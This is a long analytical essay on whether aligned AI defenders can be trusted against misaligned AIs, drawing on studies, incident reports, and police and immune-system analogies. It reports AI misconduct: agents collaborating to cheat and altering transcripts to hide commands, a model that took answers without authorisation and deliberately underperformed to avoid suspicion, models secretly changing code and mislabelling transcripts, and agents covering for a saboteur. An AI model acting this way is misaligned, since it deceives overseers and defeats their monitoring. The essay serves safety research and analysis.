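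### Correcting a misaligned teammate

Aligned agents may also have to deal with a misaligned one while they work. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, studied this in a cooking game in which four agents prepare soup together under a time limit. All four ran on GPT-5.4 mini, but in most of the 720 games one had secret instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time. It might promise to do one job and do another, take over its teammates' jobs, or leave ingredients in inconvenient places.

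The other agents named the culprit in at least 88% of the games that had one, but this often helped little. Teams recovered only when the same message named the culprit and described the problem, as in "Player 2, the right pot only has tomatoes". Such messages appeared in 61% of games with the agent that broke its promises, but in only 31% of games with the agent that misplaced ingredients, where no single action looked like the cause. The culprit's instructions were fixed, so the others had to work around it. When a teammate broke its promises, nearly half of the corrections involved agents changing their own plans to cover for it.

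Telling agents to watch more closely for a culprit helped in the hardest case, but it reduced the output of teams with no bad member by 37.5%, the equivalent of serving five soups instead of eight. If only a few teams have a misaligned member, constant suspicion could hurt the aligned side more than the sabotage does. Increasing vigilance only when there is some sign of trouble would probably be better.

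### Copies of one model

The 90% figure from the Hugging Face incident isn't the rate at which a misaligned AI could convert aligned ones, even though the incident makes AI agents look very easy to recruit. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents reached the board, and many of them found it while already looking for a way to cheat. They had similar impossible tasks and expected the same grader, so one agent's discovery was useful to all of them, but it would have been irrelevant to an agent managing a hospital's schedule.

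The agents also had nearly the same training. About 95% were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and almost all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. One OpenAI researcher noted that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. The investigators couldn't pursue this, because OpenAI had limited the investigation to seven questions and had withdrawn the internal model.

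Shared training could also explain the silence. If each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack had independently had a 1% chance of alerting a person, the chance that at least one did so would have been 99.9%. Either each agent's chance was far lower than 1%, or copies of one model behave too much alike to count as 700 separate chances. If 20 agents from another developer had also been on the board, each with an independent 10% chance of reporting the attack, the chance of at least one report from them would have been 88%. A few agents with different training could therefore protect people better than many more copies of one model, provided that somebody reads their reports.

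Agents from another developer might not behave differently, since companies use similar data and methods. Most of these experiments put copies of a single model together. Smith and colleagues paired models from different companies and found that results varied greatly with the pairing, but they tested only two agents at a time. Nobody has yet run the most direct test, which would use a large group of agents from several developers, some aligned and some not, working for different owners.

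A mixed population would also make it harder for misaligned agents to trust each other. Anyone on the message board could post under any name, and on July 13 one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another. At least 19 agents began signing messages with cryptographic keys to prove who had sent them. But a signature shows only that two messages came from the same sender, so it wouldn't have exposed a defender who had joined under its own name and was reporting everything to the authorities.

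## Relying on defenders whose alignment cannot be verified

A misaligned AI could work among the defenders, just as a defender could join the attackers' message board under its own name. It might do its job well to keep people's trust until a conflict starts, or until it can see who is likely to win.

Christiano's argument starts from a division of the world's resources between aligned and misaligned AIs, but people may not know that division. They might think that aligned AIs hold 99% of the compute and discover during an attack that the true figure was 60%.

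### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that its new security AI is aligned. It runs a test that 99% of aligned AIs pass. Unfortunately, 80% of misaligned AIs also pass, because most of them recognize the test and behave well. For 1,000 AIs like this one, the average results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 693 | 7 | 700 |
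| Misaligned | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| All | 933 | 67 | 1,000 |

Of the 933 AIs that pass, 693 are aligned, or about 74%, so passing the test raises the developer's confidence that an AI is aligned by only four percentage points. Failing is much more informative, since about 90% of the AIs that fail are misaligned.

The developer would learn more from a test that misaligned AIs found harder to pass. If only 10% of them passed, a pass would raise the chance of alignment from 70% to about 96%. Ten passes on the original test would raise it to about 95% if the results were independent. But an AI that recognizes one test can probably recognize similar ones, and if the same misaligned AIs passed every time, the chance would stay at 74%.

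Installing 1,000 copies of the model wouldn't spread the risk either. If they share the same aims, there is still about a 26% chance that all of them are misaligned.

### What tests of current models show

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's work and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. A model might learn to do what its developer wants, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, both kinds of model behave the same way and get the same scores.

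Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

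| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended largely on what it predicted would be rewarded. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and the experiments covered only coding. Safety training might also have reduced the difference. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard alignment training would be enough, because it doesn't correct a model that accurately predicts what the grader will reward.

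They planted these beliefs through training because a model may not believe a statement in its instructions. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted imperfect work because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

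An AI that seeks reward isn't necessarily plotting anything, and it might defend people well while a good grader is scoring it. It would be less reliable in a war, when the grader might stop working or the attacker might take control of it.

Improvements in test results are hard to interpret for the same reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. The cause could be better training, or the models may have realized they were being tested. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) says that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AIs would try to undermine human control. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge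 it.

### Low risk because of limited ability

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affected their behavior generally. It was less sure about misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and it listed as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic nevertheless raised its rating of overall misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

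Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

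Limited ability is a good reason not to fear today's models, but it is little help to anyone who wants to use AIs as defenders. If van Merwijk is right that a defender needs broadly the same capabilities as its attacker, an AI too weak to take over is also too weak to stop one that could. Once AIs were capable enough to be useful defenders, limited ability would no longer be a reason to trust them. They may reach that point soon. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AIs that automate AI research.

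### Defenses that an AI could neglect

A trusted but misaligned AI could also weaken the defenders by neglecting the research that would stop it, as Demski warned in reply to Buterin. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo and Davidson argued about whether people would notice.

Davidson thought the AI would be taking a risk by holding back. If people caught it missing an idea that it should have had, they could train it to stop, and the training might also remove its misalignment. Kokotajlo thought neglect would be easy to hide. He compared the AI to OpenAI, whose leaders could spend money on company rules that would keep them from gaining too much power. He argued that they mostly don't, but that few people find this suspicious because there is no consensus that they obviously should. A misaligned AI could likewise run impressive defensive projects in public and leave out the ones that would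 stop it.

Davidson proposed that the company check its AI by asking it for the 50 most promising lines of defensive research and separately asking human experts for 50. A great idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be evidence against the AI. He admitted that a company probably wouldn't make this much effort, and that it was unclear how much the check would help.

The check has to distinguish deliberate omissions from ordinary disagreement. Suppose the experts list 50 ideas, and an honest AI's list would include 30 of them and miss 20. A misaligned AI that also left out air filters, because they would ruin its plan, would miss 21. Nobody would notice the extra omission unless the experts already knew that filters were unusually important, in which case they could order the AI to work on them. Comparing the AI's list with one from another developer's AI would be more useful,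 provided the two AIs weren't misaligned in the same way.

Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could draw up a similar list for OpenAI, and nothing would happen even if the company was doing none of their top ten ideas. Finnveden thought this comparison was too pessimistic. He wrote that a company's staff have far more power over their AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI, and compared the staff to the US government and most of civil society pressing OpenAI together. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company in which everyone distrusted the AI, but he had imagined one whose leaders trusted it and worried about competitors, terrorists and China, while a few junior employees had doubts.

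That concession narrows the disagreement considerably. Davidson's check could work if a company's leaders are suspicious enough to run it and act on the result, but an AI that has behaved well for years gives them little reason to be suspicious. In the same discussion, Lifland pointed out that a misaligned AI would benefit especially from the neglect of alignment evaluation, because it would have to keep people from discovering good methods, perhaps including ones it already used itself. He thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but that an AI only somewhat more capable than humans might find it difficult.

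Lynch, Hughes and colleagues observed leading models go beyond neglecting their work. In simulated high-stakes scenarios, the models secretly changed code and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. The scenarios were artificial, so they don't show how often models would do this in real research.

### When AIs examine the evidence

People also rely on AIs to investigate misbehavior by other AIs. After the Hugging Face attack, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to study. Each would have had to read about 72 a day to finish, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable" and that might have misled them.

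The records were not fully reliable either, because some attacking agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though all were on a small scale.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for further break-ins by the company's own models. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute would need about 77 working years to repeat the review. Using Claude was reasonable, but it meant that a model from the family under suspicion decided which records people should worry about.

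There is no evidence that the AIs in either investigation lied. Ordinary mistakes are a simpler worry, because investigators can estimate their rate by rereading a random sample of transcripts. Sampling works less well against deliberate deception, because an AI that wanted to hide one important transcript could report all the others accurately. Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AIs still seem fairly bad at hiding what they have done, but he argues that people should treat an AI's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted and protect the systems that record them.

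### Checking the work without trusting its author

If people can check a piece of work directly, they don't need to know whether its author is aligned. A hospital can measure how many particles a filter removes from the air, whoever designed it. Programmers can attack a repaired program to see whether the repair works, and simple software can check a mathematical proof written by a much more capable AI.

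Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, compares how well people can evaluate different kinds of research. Work that aims to improve a number, such as the price of a sensor, is the easiest to judge. Ordinary science is harder, but people have a good record of evaluating experiments and mathematics. He is much less optimistic about conceptual research, where people can only think about whether an argument is right. For example, engineers can test whether a monitor catches 100 planted attacks, but they can't run a similar test of whether an AI that has been loyal as an assistant would stay loyal in command of an army.

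AIs could help people check other AIs' work, but Carlsmith doubts that this would always be enough. For example, he finds it hard to imagine average online gig workers evaluating new string theory research, even with such help.

Developers also cannot directly check work that the AI withholds. A company could confirm that ten vaccines from its AI were excellent without learning that the AI had held back an eleventh, for a disease the AI planned to release. Some checks, such as vaccine trials, take months, which is too slow for an emergency.

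In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Thane Ruthenis argued that even mathematical proof would fail against a superintelligence, which could exploit bugs in the proof checker or mislead people about what it had proved. People can also misunderstand a proof without a superintelligence misleading them. For example, they might take a proof that a program never leaks passwords to mean that the program is safe, when it can still delete a hospital's records. Still, a good checker makes it harder for an AI to get bad work accepted.

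### Guards without goals

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio proposes building powerful AIs that aren't agents. His "Scientist AI" would try to explain what it observed and answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals in the world and wouldn't act to change it. It could help guard against harm from other AIs. Before an agent took an important action, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and ordinary software would block the action if that chance was too high.

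A guard like this suits defensive tasks that mostly require judgment, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or reviewing software updates. It could also suggest vaccine designs for people to test. If it truly had no goals, it would have no reason to behave well only until a conflict started and then change sides.

But the guard can block only agents whose operators have installed it, so it could not block an escaped AI running on stolen servers. It could help people find that AI, but someone else would have to pursue it. If that were an AI agent, people would again have to trust it without being able to verify its alignment. An operator in a hurry could also turn the guard into something like an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best defeat the enemy and automatically carrying out each answer.

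Small risks could also add up. Suppose the guard blocks any action with more than a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. It would approve 1,000 actions that each had a 0.05% chance, and if the risks were independent, the overall chance of serious harm would be about 39%. A better guard would assess whole plans, but it would have to understand much more about what the agent was trying to achieve.

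A narrow guard, such as a model trained only to classify DNA sequences, is easier to trust because it can't plan a takeover or detect that a war has begun. It also can't detect an attack on a power station, or a dangerous sequence designed to look harmless to that model. Narrow guards can therefore handle routine screening in a single field, but people would still need a more general defender against an opponent that looks for gaps between fields.

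### Delegating step by step

Carlsmith discusses making AIs responsible for alignment research while humans still supervise them. His goal is an AI that safely does this research at least as well as the best human experts. People could let it work at full speed, evaluate the results as they arrive and step in only when they find a problem.

The AIs would do much of the research that people can check most easily, which uses experiments and mathematics. That research could produce better ways of evaluating AIs, which would help people delegate the conceptual work that is hardest to check. A defender's responsibilities could grow similarly. A city might let an AI repair one office's computers, then a hospital's, and trust it with the power grid only after people had better tools for inspecting its reasoning.

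Gradual delegation limits how much people lose if they trust a misaligned AI, and it should expose careless or impatient AIs, like those behind the break-ins of 2026. It works much less well against a patient misaligned AI, which would complete every small task as faithfully as an aligned one. A record of good behavior is useful only if the developer can also tell why the AI behaved well.

Carlsmith sees three ways of dealing with AIs that secretly scheme for power. The AIs people want to use might not scheme, people might detect or prevent the scheming, or they might get good research even from AIs that are scheming. He calls the last option "quite scary" and thinks it would probably require strong methods of checking the work. He believes there is a real chance of success, but only if developers provide enough staff, compute and time. Alignment is also a young field, with few experts and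 few examples of good work to train on. A company racing at full speed might hand over the power grid to AIs before better inspection tools existed.

Wartime command would be especially difficult to delegate in steps. To stop an attack, a defending AI might have to take control of communications, factories and weapons for a few days and then give them back. No smaller task closely resembles this, because people could have taken back control by force in all the earlier tasks.

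## Police and immune systems as models

People already depend on defenders they can't fully verify. Some police officers take bribes and some immune cells attack the body, yet most countries keep organized crime in check and most people recover from infections. LeCun pointed to police and armies when he argued that good AIs would defeat bad ones, and several groups now want AI defenses modeled on the immune system. These comparisons are useful only if whatever makes police and immune systems effective would also exist in a conflict between AIs.

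### Why states usually contain organized crime

Criminals have advantages over the police. They know their own plans, choose when to act, and can bribe, threaten and kill. States usually contain them anyway, because a state has far more money and staff than any gang, victims and witnesses report crimes, gang members inform on each other, and courts can freeze bank accounts and seize property.

Italy used all of these against the Sicilian Mafia. A 1982 law made it a crime to belong to a mafia-type organization and let courts confiscate members' assets. In 1984 Tommaso Buscetta, a senior Mafia figure whose rivals had killed several of his relatives, began explaining the organization to the magistrate Giovanni Falcone. His evidence helped put about 475 defendants on trial in Palermo in 1986. The court convicted more than 300 of them, imposing 19 life sentences and other terms totaling 2,665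 years. The Mafia murdered Falcone in 1992, but the police caught its top boss the following year. Italy had more than 1,900 homicides in 1991 and just over 300 in 2019, though the campaign against the Mafia was probably only one cause.

If aligned AIs had most of the world's compute, their greater resources would help them as they help police. Public cooperation is less certain, because a robbery has witnesses, while a break-in by an AI may leave only computer logs, which the AI might alter.

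Informants may be the hardest police advantage to reproduce. Buscetta talked because the Mafia had split and he had interests of his own, but copies of one misaligned AI might all have the same goals. AIs from different developers would be more likely to betray each other, especially if people could credibly promise not to delete an AI that informed.

Controlling money is less effective than it sounds, even against humans. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Large numbers of AI chips are harder to hide than money, so controlling compute might work better.

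### When criminals capture the police

Genaro García Luna was Mexico's secretary of public security from 2006 to 2012, during the government's war on the drug cartels. In 2023 a New York jury convicted him of taking millions of dollars in bribes from the Sinaloa cartel. In return, he had protected the cartel's drug shipments, warned it about investigations and given it information about its rivals. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to more than 38 years in prison.

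Mexico's federal police grew from roughly 6,000 officers to about 37,000 under Genaro García Luna, a security minister later convicted of taking bribes from the Sinaloa cartel. That growth should have hurt all the cartels, but it also gave the Sinaloa cartel a more powerful ally. A misaligned AI in charge of a country's defenses would be a similar problem, since every chip the government added would make the AI stronger.

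The conviction came from another country's courts, helped by testimony from former cartel members. This is a good reason to have several independent defenders. If one AI system protected the whole world, no outside institution could investigate it.

### How the body fights infection

The body begins by keeping germs out. Skin blocks them, mucus traps them, and stomach acid kills most of the ones people swallow. *Introduction to immunology and immune disorders* (Marshall, Upton and colleagues, 2024) describes two further lines of defense against germs that get through.

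The innate response starts immediately or within hours. Its cells react to features that many kinds of germs share, such as parts of bacterial cell walls, so they can attack a germ the body has never encountered.

The adaptive response is slower and more precise. Each T cell, a type of white blood cell, has receptors for one chemical structure. When a T cell finds that structure, it multiplies, and its descendants kill infected cells or direct other immune cells. B cells produce antibodies, proteins that attach to a germ and disable it or mark it for destruction. Most of these cells die after the infection, but a few survive as memory cells and respond faster if the same germ returns.

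Computer security has rough equivalents of the immune system's defenses. Hardening keeps attackers out, general monitors flag suspicious behavior, and specialists then study the attack and write a patch. Computers have an advantage over immune memory because a software company can offer the same patch to every customer at once, while a person's memory cells protect only that person.

### Days to respond, hours to multiply

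The adaptive response is too slow to stop a new infection at the start. Hadjichrysanthou, Cauët and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the within-host dynamics of influenza A virus*, fitted a model to data from 12 volunteers deliberately infected with influenza. They estimated that the virus at first doubled about every two hours, growing roughly 2,400-fold in a day. It peaked after about two and a half days.

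A specific immune response takes days to weeks, according to *Immune system ontogeny*. If influenza kept doubling every two hours for a week, it would increase more than 10²³-fold, so something else must stop the growth before the specific response arrives.

Researchers don't fully agree on what makes the influenza virus decline during an infection. Smith (2018), in *Host‐pathogen kinetics during influenza infection and coinfection*, reviewed simple models in which the virus declines because it runs out of cells to infect. These models fit the measurements well, but infections usually leave much of the lung intact, which suggests that the body's defenses limit the spread. Interferons, proteins that slow the production of virus, are an obvious candidate, but in the data Smith reviewed, some of it from mice, they became detectable only after about 48 hours, when the virus had already peaked.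 T cells arrive later, as the amount of virus falls rapidly, and most infections are over within 7 to 10 days.

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, is slower but also gets ahead of the specific immune response. The amount of virus peaks at about one week, T cells at one to two weeks, and antibodies at three to five weeks, according to *Prospects of animal models and their application in studies on adaptive immunity*. *Exploring the Role of Immune System and Inflammatory Cytokines* reports that the first antibodies become detectable between days 8 and 12.

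The body can therefore fall behind an infection for the first few days and still win, if the damage in those days isn't fatal. Similarly, a defender that needs a week to understand a new AI attack could recover from stolen files, but not from a deadly plague released on the second day.

### Defenders that attack the body

The body makes T-cell receptors partly at random, so some of them fit its own proteins. T cells mature in the thymus, an organ in the chest, where most of the cells that would attack the body die. Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji wrote in *Computer Immunology* (1997) that only about 2% of the immature T cells entering the thymus finish maturing, although nobody knew how much of the loss was due to this screening.

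Regulatory T cells monitor other immune cells and keep them from attacking healthy tissue. Karolinska Institutet's *The 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (2025) describes how Shimon Sakaguchi discovered them in 1995. They supplement screening in the thymus, which many researchers once thought fully explained why the immune system tolerates the body. Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell, who shared the prize with him, showed that a faulty gene causes a serious autoimmune disease, and Sakaguchi later proved that the same gene governs the development of regulatory T cells.

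Developers could copy both safeguards by testing a defending AI before release and having other systems monitor it afterwards. Testing would probably work less well than it does in the body, because an AI may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, which a T cell in the thymus can't do.

Even with both safeguards, the immune system often harms the body. *Estimation of prevalence of autoimmune diseases in the United States* reports that more than 15 million people in the country, or 4.6% of the population, have a diagnosed autoimmune disease. *Sex-specific and regional differences in the prevalence of diagnosed autoimmune diseases* found a rate of 8.6% among people with statutory health insurance in Germany, but the two studies used different kinds of records, so the rates aren't directly comparable. A defending AI that mistook a hospital's ordinary traffic for an attack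 and cut off its network would do similar damage. Its owners should count such mistakes as carefully as the attacks it stops.

### Cancer and trusted copies

Cancer is a better model of betrayal by an insider. A cancer cell descends from one of the body's own cells and has nearly the same genes, but mutations let it keep dividing when it should stop. Immune cells destroy some cancer cells, and the ones that escape keep multiplying. A tumor can also attract regulatory T cells, which then protect it from attack, much as García Luna's police protected a cartel. About one in five people develop cancer during their lives.

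An AI agent that has picked up a hostile instruction poses a similar problem. It runs on the same model as the agents it works with and has valid passwords, so a defense that looks for outsiders may miss it.

Cancer usually starts in a single cell while the rest of the body stays healthy. A fault from training is more like an inherited disease, because every copy of the model would have it, leaving no healthy copies to contain it.

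### The computer immune system of the 1990s

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, turned the screening of T cells into a way of detecting computer viruses. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls this the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. The method, negative selection, has three steps:

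1. Divide a clean file into short strings of equal length.
2. Generate random strings of that length, and throw away any that match a string in the file. Two strings match if they agree in at least *r* consecutive positions.
3. Keep the remaining strings as detectors, and regularly compare them with the file. If one now matches, the file has changed.

Suppose the file contains 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and *r* is 2. The program throws away the random string 1000 because its last three digits match those of 0000. It keeps 1101, which doesn't match any string in the file in two consecutive positions. If a virus later changes 0000 to 0100, the middle two digits match those of 1101, and the program reports a change.

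A few detectors can protect a file well. With strings of 32 binary digits and *r* set to 8, two random strings have about a 5% chance of matching. The chance that 46 detectors all miss one random change is therefore about 0.95⁴⁶, or 9%. In an experiment with a file of 128 strings, 46 detectors caught 84.3% of such changes, slightly fewer than predicted. Real viruses were easier to find because they changed more of the file. In one set of 100 trials, 10 detectors caught a virus every time.

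Making the detectors took a lot of computation, because the program had to generate about 35,000 random strings to find 46 that didn't match any in the 128-string file. By the paper's formula, a file twice as long would require about 24 million. Forrest and her coauthors later reported much faster methods for some matching rules.

Each computer makes its own random detectors, so an attack that gets past one computer may still fail at the next. If 10 computers each had an independent 50% chance of missing an attack, all 10 would miss it about 0.1% of the time. Companies that all used the same AI monitor would lose this benefit.

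By 1997, Forrest and colleagues were also monitoring programs by recording the requests that each one normally made to the operating system, in sequences of six. A mail program produced 891 different sequences during their tests. When somebody broke in through one of the programs they studied, typically 1% to 20% of the sequences were unfamiliar. But normal behavior also changes, and the record for a printing program grew from 171 sequences to 354 during a four-month trial. The researchers preferred missing some attacks to raising false alarms, because another layer of defense might catch what one layer missed.

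These methods would be weak against a misaligned AI that builds up power slowly. The record of normal behavior has to be made before the AI becomes misaligned, because otherwise its misaligned behavior would be recorded as normal. The 1994 paper also notes that its method would miss a virus made entirely from pieces of the original file, though it describes such a virus as very hard to design. Similarly, an AI might take over through actions that are each routine, such as renting servers, hiring contractors and ordering parts.

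### Newer proposals

*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) calls for defensive AIs that learn what is normal in a power grid or a DNA laboratory, then contain anything unusual before people notice it. The ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *AI Immune System (AIS)* proposes a network of AIs that would find and neutralize deviant agents, because human judgment would be too slow.

*Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed design. The system would check an agent's reasoning, memory and tool use while the agent works. After an attack, it would create a "vaccine", which might be a simple rule or a small adjustment inside the model, and share it with other agents. The design adds an automatic response and shared memory to what Forrest's programs did.

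A simulated thymus would first test each vaccine on harmless behavior and reject any that blocked more than a set share of it, typically between 1% and 5%. Even a vaccine that passed could be disruptive. If a hospital's agents took 10,000 harmless actions a day, a vaccine would block 100 of them at the 1% limit and 500 at the 5% limit.

Shen and colleagues haven't tested the system in large-scale experiments, and they warn that constant checking might make agents too slow for some work. They would require senders to sign vaccines digitally to keep attackers from spreading fake ones, but a trusted agent that had turned against its owners could still sign a harmful one. The body has a similar weakness. HIV infects helper T cells, which direct much of the immune response, and so disables the defenses that depend on them.

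### Where both comparisons fail

Police and immune systems often fail. The United States had about 17,000 murders in 2024, and its police typically solve only half to two-thirds of such cases. Seasonal influenza kills more than 300,000 people a year worldwide. Countries survive these losses, but they couldn't recover from even one AI takeover.

Recovery in nature can also require enormous losses. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to control its rabbits, and at first the virus killed more than 99% of those it infected. Over the following years, milder strains spread more widely because infected rabbits lived longer and had more time to pass them on, and the surviving rabbits had more resistant offspring. The species survived, but few people would call a similar outcome for humanity a successful defense.

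The virus's need for living hosts also helped the rabbits. Criminals often depend on their victims too, since a gang can't collect protection money from a shop it has destroyed. A misaligned AI would have a similar reason for restraint while it needed people to run power stations and make chips. That reason would disappear once robots could do this work, so both comparisons are more reliable for the near future than for a world with automated factories.

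A bigger difference is that police officers and criminals are about equally intelligent, and viruses can't plan. Viruses evolve around immunity only through chance mutations, whereas a misaligned AI could study the defenders' published designs and practice against its own copy of their software. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop an AI designed to evade them.

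Random detectors would make this kind of practice less useful, because the attacker couldn't know exactly what each computer's detectors would flag. But a more intelligent attacker might avoid the computers. A detector that monitors files would not catch the AI persuading the official in charge to switch the detector off.
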